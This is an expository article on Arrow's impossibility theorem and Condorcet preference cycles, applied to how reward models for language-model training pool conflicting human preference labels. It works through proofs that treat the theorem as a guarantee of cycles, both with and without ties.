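# Arrow's Theorem, Preference Cycles and the Pooling of Human Feedback in Reward Models

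## Group rankings, preference labels and reward scores

A reward model gives a numerical score to text from a language model. Developers use these scores to train chatbots, and the higher the score, the more strongly training pushes the chatbot towards that kind of text. To build a reward model, developers have human annotators label the better of two responses to the same prompt, then fit the model to a large collection of these labels at once.

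Annotators disagree, so fitting a reward score requires some way of resolving their disagreements. Social choice theory has long studied a similar problem, which is how a group should rank options given what each member prefers. Its best-known result is Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, published in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), which shows that no method of combining individual rankings can meet five modest-looking conditions at once.

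People who write about AI often discuss Arrow's theorem alongside reward modelling. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert lists it among the results that exposed the limits of utility theory, the theory behind fitting a single reward score. Whether the theorem constrains reward models depends on how closely the details of the two settings match.

### From comparisons to scores

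*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example of preference data. A student asks a chatbot how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology, a reasonable explanation and a new deadline. The other advises the student to blame a busy schedule and adds that professors have to deal with it. An annotator labels the first response as better, and the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response become one record in the dataset.

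One reason to ask annotators for comparisons instead of marks out of ten is that, as Lambert notes, people can usually say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that comparisons are simple and fit existing statistical models of choice. The response options vary. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so annotators had to favor one answer, while the public comparison site Arena lets people declare a tie. Most developers then reduce these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected".

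The usual bridge from labels to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each response a score r. The model then sets the probability that a person prefers response A to response B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 about 88 per cent. As Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes no probability. Suppose a person perceives each response's reward plus a random error, and picks the response with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the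 exact probability of each choice.

Training looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable. For each label the developer computes

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

and adjusts the reward model to bring the average loss down. A model that puts the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one incurs a loss of 0.31 on that label; with the order reversed, the loss is 1.31.

When labels conflict, the average loss is lowest at a finite gap between the two scores. Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two responses and 70 choose A. The pooled share for A, meaning the fraction of labels in its favour, is 0.7. The average loss is lowest when the formula also returns 0.7, which takes a gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If every annotator had chosen A, training would have kept widening the gap. The same gap of 0.85 would result if each annotator had wavered and picked A with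 probability 0.7, so the scores can't distinguish disagreement between annotators from uncertainty within each one.

Hardly any pair of responses gets a hundred labels, of course. In practice the scores come from a neural network, normally a language model with a small added component that turns its internal state at the end of the text into one number. Such a network can score responses that no annotator has ever seen, and this is what makes it useful in the next stage, reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of responses with high scores. To keep the chatbot from drifting too far, the developer subtracts a penalty: a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the chatbot's distribution over responses has moved from its starting point. The ideal solution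 has a compact form:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

If two responses start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one ends up about 7 times as likely as the other when β is 0.5, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1. This is why Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model can become large in the chatbot. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the chatbot on the labels without a separate reward model. It still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but expresses the reward in terms of the chatbot's own probabilities.

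### Reward models in 2026

Human preference is now one source of reward among several. Developers let a computer check the answer where it can, as with a sum or a program that must pass tests. NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a training run that sends each sample to either an automatic verifier or a reward model. For conversational quality, NVIDIA trained a separate "alignment teacher", mainly on human-preference rewards, and the Super model then learned from it.

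Many developers have also moved from reward models that output only a score to generative reward models, which are language models that write out their reasoning before judging. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) justifies the move by citing several studies in which generative models generalised better than traditional Bradley–Terry ones. The generative reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) weighs the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, gives each a helpfulness score, and judges which is better. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek dropped conventional scalar reward models altogether and had the language model grade responses against written rubrics, with only a small set of human annotations.

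The Bradley–Terry reward model is the textbook case and the one theorists analyse, but it no longer describes every leading system. Many newer designs still use human comparisons; NVIDIA's judges learned partly from public datasets of human preferences. The reinforcement-learning step in these designs also still needs a number for each response. *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, for instance, compares every pair of sampled responses to a prompt and then aggregates the results into scores.

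### From one person's preferences to a group's

Zeng and colleagues introduce reward functions with a single decision maker, whose preferences are complete (any two options can be compared) and transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). A reward function can represent such preferences by giving the better option the higher number. A pool of annotators, by contrast, may disagree. One may reward length because it looks helpful, another may be impressed by a confident tone, and two reasonable people may read the instructions differently. Halpern and colleagues argue that when annotators truly disagree, fitting a reward model involves deciding how to combine their judgments as well as statistical estimation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that pooling comparisons from many people produces a score that reflects a particular way of aggregating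 them, which depends on the loss function and the pairs the developer samples, rather than a neutral "human preference".

Voting theory starts with a fixed set of alternatives and a fixed, finite group of voters, each of whom ranks all the alternatives. A complete and transitive ranking is called a strict order if it has no ties and a weak order if ties are allowed. Three alternatives allow 6 strict orders and 13 weak ones. A profile lists every voter's ranking, so three voters with weak orders over three alternatives can produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 different profiles. An aggregation rule takes any profile and returns a group comparison of every pair of alternatives. In reward modelling, annotators correspond to voters and responses to alternatives.

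The most familiar rule is pairwise majority, under which the group puts A above B if more than half of its members do. Condorcet found in 1785 that this rule can rank the options in a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) opens with his example. Voter 1 ranks A first, then B, then C. Voter 2 ranks them B, C, A, and voter 3 ranks them C, A, B. The table shows how each votes on each pair.

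| Pair | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | B | A | A wins, 2 to 1 |
| B against C | B | B | C | B wins, 2 to 1 |
| C against A | A | C | C | C wins, 2 to 1 |

A majority of the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, even though each voter's own ranking is consistent. The cycle is strict because each of these preferences has an outright majority. No alternative is best, because for each one, two of the three voters prefer another.

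This cycle lets whoever sets the order of the votes pick the winner. Suppose the group votes in rounds, with the winner of the first vote facing the remaining alternative. If A faces B first, A wins that round and then loses to C. If B faces C first, A wins overall, and if C faces A first, B wins overall. Arrow came to defend the requirement of a transitive group ranking because it makes the group's choice independent of the path taken to it.

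### Arrow's five conditions

Earlier writers, including Condorcet, had studied voting methods one at a time. Arrow instead asked which of all conceivable methods satisfy certain conditions. The now-standard form of his theorem has five conditions, and each example below is a rule that breaks one of them.

- Unrestricted domain: the rule must deliver a result for every possible profile. A rule that works only when all voters judge responses by how close they come to some ideal length, and gives no answer otherwise, fails.
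- Transitivity: the group comparison must always be a weak order, so it may contain ties but never a cycle. Pairwise majority fails on Condorcet's profile.
- Unanimity: if every individual strictly prefers one alternative to another, so must the group. A rule that always ranks the alternatives alphabetically fails as soon as everybody prefers B to A.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the group comparison of two alternatives may depend only on how individuals compare those two. The Borda count, which ranks alternatives by their total pairwise wins across all voters, fails.
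- Non-dictatorship: there must be no individual whose strict preferences the group adopts in every profile. A rule that copies voter 1's ranking fails.

IIA is the least intuitive of these, and a second profile from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy helps explain it. The three voters now rank the alternatives B, A, C; C, A, B; and B, C, A. Only B has moved since Condorcet's example, so voter 1 still prefers A to C, and the other two still prefer C to A. Under IIA the group must therefore rank A and C relative to each other as it did before. The Borda count violates this condition. In Condorcet's profile each alternative has 3 pairwise wins, so all three tie. In the new profile B has 4, C has 3 and A has 2, so C moves ahead of A although no voter has changed their mind about that pair.

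By Arrow's theorem, no aggregation rule satisfies all five conditions when there are at least three alternatives and at least two individuals.

The difficulty starts with three alternatives; with two, pairwise majority satisfies every condition. With three or more, pairwise majority fails only transitivity, the Borda count only IIA, the alphabetical ranking only unanimity, and the copying rule only non-dictatorship. Arrow called the conditions value judgments, and much of the later debate is about which one to give up. A designer who gives up transitivity and keeps the other four must accept that some profile will produce a group preference that is not a weak order and, with some care over ties, that it will contain a cycle.

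A reward model seems to leave no room for that choice. Because its scores are numbers, they always give a transitive ranking, whatever labels went in. If r(A) exceeds r(B) and r(B) exceeds r(C), then r(A) exceeds r(C). Suppose Condorcet's three voters are annotators, and A, B and C are three responses to the student's question about the late assignment. In their pooled labels, A beats B two thirds of the time, B beats C two thirds of the time, and C beats A two thirds of the time. No three scores can agree with all three majorities. Training will still return scores, but they cannot represent the cycle in the annotators' preferences.

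## Arrow's theorem as a guarantee of cycles, without ties

Pairwise majority produces a cycle on Condorcet's profile. Arrow's theorem amounts to a more general result, that every rule meeting his other four conditions produces a cycle on at least one profile.

Most proofs of the theorem show that there is a dictator without constructing a cycle. They start with a set of voters who can impose their view and shrink it until one person is left, or they look for a voter whose change of mind changes the result and show that this voter is a dictator. In *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, D'Antoni (2024) instead takes an arbitrary non-dictatorial rule and uses little more than binary digits to find a profile for which the rule produces a cycle.

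The proof assumes that each voter ranks the alternatives without ties and that the rule always puts one alternative in each pair above the other. Majority voting therefore qualifies only when the number of voters is odd. Rules that can return a tie need a longer argument.

### Three digits for a ranking

Suppose we ask each voter whether they prefer alternative A to B, B to C, and C to A, and write 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each voter's answers form one of eight possible three-digit strings. Six of these correspond to the strict orders of A, B and C, and the other two correspond to no strict order.

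| Code | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 110 | A, B, C |
| 011 | B, C, A |
| 101 | C, A, B |
| 100 | A, C, B |
| 010 | B, A, C |
| 001 | C, B, A |
| 111 | none: A over B, B over C, C over A |
| 000 | none: B over A, C over B, A over C |

Because the questions run in a circle, three yeses make a cycle, three noes make the reverse cycle, and any mixture of yes and no is a ranking. A code is therefore transitive exactly when it contains both digits, which makes transitivity easy to check.

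A profile is then a grid with a row for each voter and a column for each question. Condorcet's profile looks like this:

| | A over B? | B over C? | C over A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 (A, B, C) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 2 (B, C, A) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Voter 3 (C, A, B) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every voter's row contains both a 0 and a 1, but the majority's row is 111. D'Antoni shortens the notation further by reading each column from top to bottom as a binary number. The columns here are 101, 110 and 011, or 5, 6 and 3 in decimal, so he would write the profile as (5, 6, 3). Three such numbers form a profile only if no voter's row is 000 or 111.

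### One function for every pair

In the grid, IIA means that the group's digit at the foot of a column depends only on that column. A rule that satisfies IIA therefore splits into three functions, s₁, s₂ and s₃, one for each question. Each takes a column of digits and returns a single digit. The Borda count violates IIA, so it doesn't split this way.

Unanimity settles two values of each function. A column of all 0s must return 0, and a column of all 1s must return 1.

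These two conditions already rule out almost every way of turning voters' rankings into a group ranking. With three voters and three alternatives there are 216 strict profiles, and D'Antoni counts more than 10^168 ways of assigning a ranking to each of them. A function that takes a column of three digits has eight possible inputs, and unanimity fixes its output for two of them. That leaves 2⁶ = 64 possible functions for each question, and 64³ = 262,144 ways to choose one function for each of the three questions.

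Transitivity cuts the number much further, because a rule that never cycles must use the same function for all three questions. Suppose the voters' answers to "A over B?" form any column m, their answers to "B over C?" form the opposite column m′, with every digit flipped, and they all give the same answer to "C over A?". Each voter's row then contains a digit and its opposite, so it is a genuine ranking for every m.

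Suppose s₁(m) and s₂(m′) were both 1. If the voters all answer 1 to the remaining question, the group's code is 111, a cycle. Suppose instead that both were 0. If the voters all answer 0, the group's code is 000. A rule that never cycles must avoid both, so

s₁(m) = 1 − s₂(m′)

The argument works for any two of the three questions, in either order. It follows that s₃(m) also equals 1 − s₂(m′), which makes s₁ and s₃ the same function. Comparing both s₁ and s₂ with s₃ in the same way shows that they agree as well. So there is a single function s, and it satisfies

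s(m) = 1 − s(m′)

In words, if every voter reverses their answer, the group reverses its answer too. Economists call a rule neutral if it uses the same function for every pair. Neutrality follows from Arrow's conditions, although he did not list it as one of them, and a rule that lacks it will cycle somewhere.

For example, suppose two voters agree that the group will adopt their preference when they have the same one, and will otherwise prefer whichever alternative comes first in the alphabet. This rule satisfies unanimity and IIA, and neither voter is a dictator. It isn't neutral, because a disagreement gives 1 for "A over B?" and "B over C?" but 0 for "C over A?". Suppose voter 1 ranks the alternatives B, C, A and voter 2 ranks them C, A, B. They disagree about A and B, so the group prefers A. They disagree about B and C, so the group prefers B. Both rank C above A, so the group does too,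 which gives the cycle 111.

The two-voter case is immediate. The voters disagree only on columns 01 and 10. These are opposites, so s returns 1 on exactly one of them, and the voter whose entry in that column is 1 is a dictator.

### Three voters, eight rules

With three voters, six columns contain both digits, and they form three opposite pairs: 001 and 110, 010 and 101, 011 and 100. s must take opposite values on the two members of each pair, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules, few enough to check by hand.

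Three of them are dictatorships. The others are majority rule, a minority rule that sides with the lone dissenter, and three "inverse dictators", which reverse one particular voter's preference unless all the voters agree. For each non-dictatorial rule, D'Antoni gives a profile that defeats it, and the table shows his numbers as rankings.

| Rule | Columns | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Group's code |
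|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator (voter 1, 2 or 3) | none exists | – | – | – | never 000 or 111 |
| Majority | (3, 5, 6) | B, C, A | C, A, B | A, B, C | 111 |
| Minority | (3, 5, 6) | B, C, A | C, A, B | A, B, C | 000 |
| Inverse of voter 1 | (1, 2, 7) | C, B, A | B, C, A | C, A, B | 111 |
| Inverse of voter 2 | (1, 4, 7) | B, C, A | C, B, A | C, A, B | 111 |
| Inverse of voter 3 | (2, 4, 7) | B, C, A | C, A, B | C, B, A | 111 |

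Under the inverse of voter 1, the group reverses voter 1's preference on each pair unless the voters are unanimous. In the profile shown, all three voters prefer C to A, so the group does too. Voter 1 prefers B to A and C to B, so the group prefers A to B and B to C. Together with its preference for C over A, these form a cycle.

A dictatorship avoids cycles because the group's code is the dictator's own row, and no voter's row is 000 or 111. This completes the proof for three voters.

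D'Antoni counts 128 candidate rules for four voters, 32,768 for five and more than two billion for six. Checking every rule soon becomes impractical, so larger groups need a general argument.

### Any number of voters

A set of voters is a winning coalition if the group prefers one alternative to another whenever exactly those voters do and everyone else has the opposite preference. Because the rule uses one function for every pair, a coalition that wins on A against B also wins on B against C and on C against A. The group's preference reverses when every voter's does, so exactly one of any two opposing camps wins. By unanimity, the coalition of all voters wins. Adding members to a winning coalition can make it lose. Under the minority rule with three voters, for example, a single voter wins against the other two, so a coalition of one stops winning when a second voter joins.

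Now suppose that some voter, V, wins alone against all the others. If V is not a dictator, there must be a column on which the group goes against V. If necessary, flip every digit in that column, so that V's digit is 0 and the group's is 1. Then build a profile from three columns:

- under "A over B?", only V has a 1;
- under "B over C?", put the column just found;
- under "C over A?", everyone has a 1.

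The group's digit is 1 each time, which makes a cycle. V's row is 101, the ranking C, A, B. Every other voter's row begins with 0 and ends with 1, so it is either 011 or 001. All of these rows are valid rankings, so the profile is legitimate.

The remaining possibility is that nobody wins alone. Choose a winning coalition that has no smaller winning coalition inside it. It has at least two members, so one can divide it into two non-empty blocs, P and Q. Call everybody outside it R. Neither P nor Q wins by itself, because the chosen coalition contains no smaller winner. Their opponents must therefore win: Q and R together beat P, and P and R together beat Q. Give the three blocs these rankings:

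| Bloc | Ranking | A over B? | B over C? | C over A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Q | A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R | B, C, A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Coalition in favour | | P and Q | Q and R | P and R |

All three coalitions in the bottom row win, so the group's code is 111. R can't be empty, because Q would then contain everyone who opposes P and would win by itself, which the choice of coalition rules out.

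The rankings in this table are Condorcet's, with blocs of voters in place of his three individuals. Some version of his example therefore produces a cycle under every rule in which no single voter can beat all the others. A rule that lets one voter do so may produce a cycle only with the other kind of profile, in which all voters agree about one pair.

The result for three alternatives extends easily to larger sets. If the voters rank three alternatives in a way that produces a cycle and put all the others below them in an agreed order, then by IIA the others don't affect the cycle. A rule also can't avoid cycles by having a different dictator for each set of three. The sets {A, B, C} and {B, C, D}, for example, share the pair B and C, and two people can't both dictate the same pair, because they may disagree about it. Overlaps like this connect every set of three to every other, so the dictator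 would have to be the same person for all of them.

### Finding the profile

The proof can also be followed as a procedure. One lists the columns for which s returns 1, as numbers, and takes the lowest. Removing members from a coalition lowers its number, so the lowest number belongs to a winning coalition that contains no smaller winning coalition. If the number is a power of two, the coalition is a single voter, and one searches the list for a column in which that voter has a 0. Otherwise, one divides the coalition into two blocs.

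D'Antoni works through majority rule with seven voters. A column wins if it contains at least four 1s, and the lowest such number is 15, or 0001111 in binary: voters 4 to 7 against voters 1 to 3. He obtains the other two columns by subtraction. The highest possible column is 127, so the second is 127 − 15 + 1 = 113 and the third is 127 − 1 = 126. Written out in binary, the profile (15, 113, 126) is:

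| Voter | A over B? (15) | B over C? (113) | C over A? (126) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | B, C, A |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | B, C, A |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | B, C, A |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | C, A, B |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | C, A, B |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | C, A, B |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A, B, C |
| Votes in favour | 4 | 4 | 6 | |

A beats B by 4 votes to 3, B beats C by 4 to 3, and C beats A by 6 to 1. Voters 4 to 6 are bloc P, voter 7 is bloc Q, and voters 1 to 3 are bloc R. The grid printed in the original has the digits of 114 in its last column where those of 126 belong. The misprinted grid is a different profile, though it is also cyclic, with three majorities of 4 to 3.

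D'Antoni also doesn't mention that the subtraction works only when the lowest winning number is odd. It makes the last voter a bloc of one, so that voter has to belong to the winning coalition. For example, if a rule for four voters ignores voter 4 and takes the majority of the other three, its lowest winning column is 0110, or 6. Subtraction gives 10 and 14 for the other two columns, and voter 3's row becomes 111, which is not a ranking. Dividing the coalition by hand avoids this problem. If voter 2 is one bloc and voter 3 the other, the columns are 6, 11 and 13. Voters 1 to 4 then rank the alternatives BCA, CAB, ABC and BCA, and the rule produces a cycle.

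The recipe works even if the rule makes no sense. For seven voters, 2⁶³ functions meet the conditions on s, about nine quintillion, and D'Antoni had a computer pick one at random. Its lowest winning column was 4, or 0000100, so under this rule voter 5 can beat the other six. The next two columns on the list, 5 and 7, both include voter 5, but 9 represents only voters 4 and 7. The profile (4, 9, 127) therefore produces a cycle. Voter 5 ranks the alternatives C, A, B; voters 4 and 7 rank them B, C, A; and the other four rank them C, B, A. D'Antoni admits that the search can become laborious in larger groups, since each additional voter doubles the number of columns.

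### A route through pivotal voters

A related proof derives the cycle without first showing that the rule treats all pairs alike. In *Arrow's Impossibility Without Unanimity*, Mossel (2009) uses the same coding, with 1 and −1 as the digits, and rediscovers an argument by the economist Salvador Barberà. A voter is pivotal on a pair if some combination of the other voters' answers leaves the decision to that voter.

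Suppose voter 1 is pivotal on A against B, and voter 2 is pivotal on B against C. We fill in the "A over B?" column with answers that leave the decision to voter 1, and keep voter 1's cell blank. We do the same for "B over C?", keeping voter 2's cell blank. In the last column, "C over A?", we give voter 1 the opposite of their answer on B and C, and everybody else the opposite of their answer on A and B. Each row now contains two opposite answers, so it will be a genuine ranking however we fill the blanks. The last column has no blanks, so the group's answer there is settled. We can fill voter 1's blank so that the group's first answer matches it, and voter 2's blank so that the second does too. The group then has the same answer in all three columns, which is a cycle.

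A rule that never cycles therefore can't have different pivotal voters on different pairs. Unanimity guarantees that each pair has at least one pivotal voter, since otherwise the group's answer could never change. So one voter alone is pivotal on every pair, and by unanimity the group must agree with that voter.

Mossel also shows that the guarantee fails without unanimity. For example, a rule that always puts C last and decides between A and B by majority vote satisfies IIA, has no dictator and never cycles, but it ranks C last even if every voter ranks C first. In general, the IIA rules that never cycle sort the alternatives into tiers whose order no vote can change. Within a tier of two, the voters may decide by almost any method. Within a tier of three or more, the group's ranking is always one particular voter's ranking or always its reverse.

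A computer has also checked the one-function case of the theorem. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem via Kalai's Fourier Analysis*, a file written for the proof checker Lean, proves that a function must be a dictatorship if it respects unanimity, never yields a cycle, and reverses its result when every voter reverses their vote. The proof uses a formula for the probability of a cycle when voters choose their rankings at random.

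### What the equivalence means

Textbooks usually present Arrow's theorem as an impossibility, whereas D'Antoni proves that something exists. For rules that accept every profile, two conditional statements express the theorem:

- If a rule satisfies unanimity and IIA and is transitive, it has a dictator.
- If a rule satisfies unanimity and IIA and has no dictator, some profile makes it intransitive.

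With unanimity and IIA held fixed, Arrow's theorem and the guarantee of cycles are contrapositives of each other. Either follows from the other by logic alone, without any facts about voting, which is a much closer link than the trivial equivalence of any two proved theorems. Livson and Prokopenko (2025) explain this in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* before extending D'Antoni's method to rankings with ties. When comparisons are strict, an intransitive result always contains a cycle. Three digits that don't form a ranking must be 000 or 111, which are both cycles, and if transitivity fails for a longer list of alternatives, it fails for some three of them.

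The existence form dates back to the original theorem in 1950, when Arrow announced in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* that, for any method meeting his conditions, some set of individual preferences produces something other than an ordering. D'Antoni contributes a proof of the result in that form and says where to find such preferences.

Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko (2026), in *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox*, instead describe the cycle as a failure of unrestricted domain. On their definition an aggregation rule must return a ranking, so it can't handle a profile that leads to a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the demand for a ranking as a separate condition, so that one can ask what happens when it is dropped. The mathematics is the same under either description.

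D'Antoni proves that for every rule there is a profile that defeats it, which doesn't imply that a single profile defeats every rule. In Condorcet's example, which defeats majority rule, voter 1 ranks the alternatives B, C, A. A rule that inverts voter 1's ranking gives the group the ranking A, C, B, so the same profile doesn't defeat it. Condorcet's example therefore shows that majority rule can fail, but it doesn't prove Arrow's theorem, because it leaves open whether some other rule might succeed. Arrow used it only as an illustration and needed a further argument to exclude the other rules.

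The theorem also does not imply that cycles are common. *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem*, a 2020 paper on how often they occur, italicizes "some" when it states that some set of rankings makes the outcome intransitive. Mossel notes that if each of n voters picks one of the six rankings of three options at random, the theorem implies only that the chance of a cycle is at least 1 in 6ⁿ. For seven voters, that is 1 in 279,936. The real frequency depends on the rule and on people's preferences.

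A particular set of preferences may contain no cycle. If all seven voters in D'Antoni's example had ranked the alternatives A, B, C, majority rule would have returned A, B, C, even though the same rule cycles on (15, 113, 126). Arrow likewise noted that the paradox of majority voting "need not occur". A developer with one collection of labels therefore can't infer from the theorem that its majorities form a cycle. The developer would need to examine the labels to find out, and also to settle the separate question of whether a reward score can represent them.

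## What changes in the theorem when ties are allowed

D'Antoni's proof excludes ties, but Arrow's theorem allows them in both the voters' rankings and the group's. With ties allowed, Arrow's conditions still guarantee a cycle, but it may contain only one strict preference.

### A third symbol

Livson and Prokopenko extended D'Antoni's method to ties in a paper they first posted in October 2025. They keep the three questions "A over B?", "B over C?" and "C over A?", and add the symbol e for a tie. The code e10, for example, means that A and B are tied and both are above C. Three questions with three possible answers give 27 codes.

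A code represents a valid ranking if it is eee (a three-way tie) or contains both a 0 and a 1. With more than three alternatives, every set of three must pass this test.

| Kind of code | Example | Meaning of the example | Number of codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict order | 110 | A over B, B over C, A over C | 6 |
| Weak order with one tie | e10 | A tied with B, both over C | 6 |
| Three-way tie | eee | A, B and C all tied | 1 |
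| Strict cycle | 111 | A over B, B over C, C over A | 2 |
| Cycle with one tie | 11e | A over B, B over C, C tied with A | 6 |
| Cycle with two ties | 1ee | A over B, B tied with C, C tied with A | 6 |

The code 1ee violates transitivity. The group ranks B at least as high as C, and C at least as high as A. Transitivity then requires it to rank B at least as high as A, but it ranks A above B.

Livson and Prokopenko call all 14 invalid codes preference cycles. They define a cycle as a chain of alternatives that returns to its start, where each alternative is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better. They prove that a relation comparing every pair is intransitive exactly when it contains such a cycle. This makes Arrow's theorem easy to state as a guarantee of cycles, but "cycle" now covers both 111, where every alternative loses to another, and 1ee, where only B does.

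### How the proof changes

IIA still splits a rule into a separate function for each pair. With ties allowed, three voters can answer on a pair in 27 ways instead of 8. Unanimity fixes the output for two of these, and each of the other 25 can have any of three outputs. That gives 3²⁵ possible functions for each pair, or about 847 billion, compared with 64 without ties.

The binary proof also assumed that one of any two opposing camps must win. With ties, there may be no winner. Livson and Prokopenko therefore begin by showing that a transitive rule can't return a tie on a pair unless some voter is indifferent between the two alternatives.

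Suppose the voters' answers to "A over B?" form a column m of 0s and 1s, and the group's answer is e, a tie. Suppose also that each voter gives the opposite answer to "C over A?", forming the column m′, and call the group's answer v. If every voter answers 1 to "B over C?", so does the group, and its code e1v is a ranking only if v is 0. If every voter answers 0 instead, the group's code is e0v, which is a ranking only if v is 1. The voters' answers to "C over A?" are the same in both cases, so by IIA v is the same too, and at least one of the two codes is not a ranking.

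A transitive rule therefore returns only 0s and 1s on columns without ties. It also uses the same function for every pair, by the argument from the binary proof.

Livson and Prokopenko call a voter a decisive deviator if the group sides with that voter on some pair when everybody else has the opposite preference. In the next lemma, they show that under a transitive rule such a voter is a dictator. This needs proof because a dictator must also prevail when some of the other voters are indifferent.

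Suppose V is a decisive deviator but not a dictator. On some pair, say B and C, there is then a column in which V has a strict preference and the group doesn't adopt it. Suppose V's answer there is 0, so the group's is 1 or e. (If V's answer is 1, one swaps the 0s and 1s in what follows.) Now put that column in the middle of this profile:

| | A over B? | B over C? | C over A? |
|---|---|---|---|
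| V | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Everyone else | 0 | 0, e or 1 | 1 |
| Group | 1 | 1 or e | 1 |

Each voter's row contains a 0 and a 1, so all the rankings are valid. The group's code is 111 or 1e1, and both are cycles.

The rest of the proof of Theorem 4.2.1, their version of Arrow's theorem, follows D'Antoni. A voter who can win alone against all the others is a decisive deviator and hence a dictator. If there is no such voter, three blocs with Condorcet's rankings produce 111, as before. So any rule that accepts every profile of weak orders, satisfies unanimity and IIA, and has no dictator will produce a cycle on some profile.

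The kind of cycle depends on the step at which the rule fails. A rule that returns a tie when no voter is indifferent fails at the first step, where the codes are e1v and e0v, and any cycle found at that step contains a tie.

### A rule that never produces a strict cycle

Suppose a group prefers one response to another only if every annotator does, and otherwise declares a tie. For rankings without ties, *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness* (Duddy and Piggins, 2016) explains that this is what the economist Amartya Sen called the Pareto extension rule. It satisfies unanimity by design, and it satisfies IIA because the group's preference between two responses depends only on how annotators rank those two. If there are at least two annotators, none is a dictator, because each can block the others' preferences.

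Now suppose that one annotator ranks three responses C, B, A and another ranks them A, C, B.

| | A over B? | B over C? | C over A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 (C, B, A) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Annotator 2 (A, C, B) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Group | e | 0 | e |

The annotators agree only that C is better than B, so the group ranks C above B and ties A with both. This is a cycle with ties, as the theorem requires. But the group ranks no response above A or C, so either would be an acceptable choice, whereas in Condorcet's cycle every response has another ranked above it.

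This rule can't produce a strict cycle on any profile, because whenever the group strictly prefers one response to another, so does annotator 1, whose ranking contains no cycle. On Condorcet's profile the annotators disagree about every pair, so the rule returns a three-way tie, which is a valid weak order.

Once the group may declare ties, Arrow's conditions guarantee only that there is a cycle, which may be strict or include ties. Under some rules, only cycles with ties occur.

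### Cycles through every alternative

A cycle among three alternatives may leave a fourth that the group prefers to all of them. Livson and Prokopenko's Theorem 4.3.2 shows that, under the same conditions, every rule has some profile that produces a total preference cycle, which passes through every alternative.

Their strict version reuses the three columns from the three-alternative proof. With four alternatives, the resulting group relation matches the alphabetical ranking A, B, C, D, except that it puts D above A.

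Livson and Prokopenko remark that a total cycle "precludes any global ranking information", so that one can't identify a first-ranked alternative, a second-ranked one and so on. It is true that no alternative in a total cycle is strictly preferred to all the others, because the one before it in the chain is at least as good. But the remark is too strong for cycles with ties. Suppose that, under the unanimity-or-tie rule, one annotator ranks four responses A, B, C, D and another ranks them D, C, A, B. They agree only that A is better than B, so the group prefers A to B and all other pairs are tied. This makes a total cycle, with A above B, B tied with C, C tied with D, and D tied with A. Still, B is the only response the group ranks below another, which is a good reason to discard it.

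Strict total cycles can contain ranking information too. In the four-alternative cycle above, A and B each win two of their comparisons, while C and D each win one. Any strict cycle through four alternatives has these counts, because each alternative wins and loses at least once and so has one or two wins, and the six wins can then only divide as 2, 2, 1, 1. In Livson and Prokopenko's construction, the differences grow with the number of alternatives. With ten, the first two each beat eight others and the last two each beat one. One can dispute whether win counts are a good basis for choosing, but they are still available in a cycle. However, every alternative in a strict total cycle loses to at least one other.

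### If ties need not be transitive

Under the unanimity-or-tie rule, ties can be intransitive, but the group's strict preferences are always transitive. If everyone prefers A to B and B to C, then everyone prefers A to C. Economists call a relation whose strict preferences are transitive quasi-transitive.

A group may need only quasi-transitivity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow valued transitivity because it secures path independence, and Charles Plott showed in 1973 that quasi-transitivity is enough for this. In Plott's procedure, the group divides the alternatives into smaller sets, keeps all the best ones from each, and then chooses among those it has kept. In the two-annotator example, the group chooses A and C however it divides the alternatives.

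The procedure depends on keeping tied alternatives under consideration. Suppose instead that a coin toss settles each tie at once. The group compares A with C, and A wins the toss. It then compares A with B, and B wins the toss. B is chosen, although both annotators prefer C to B. A cycle with ties can therefore still lead to a bad choice when a group must pick one winner at every step.

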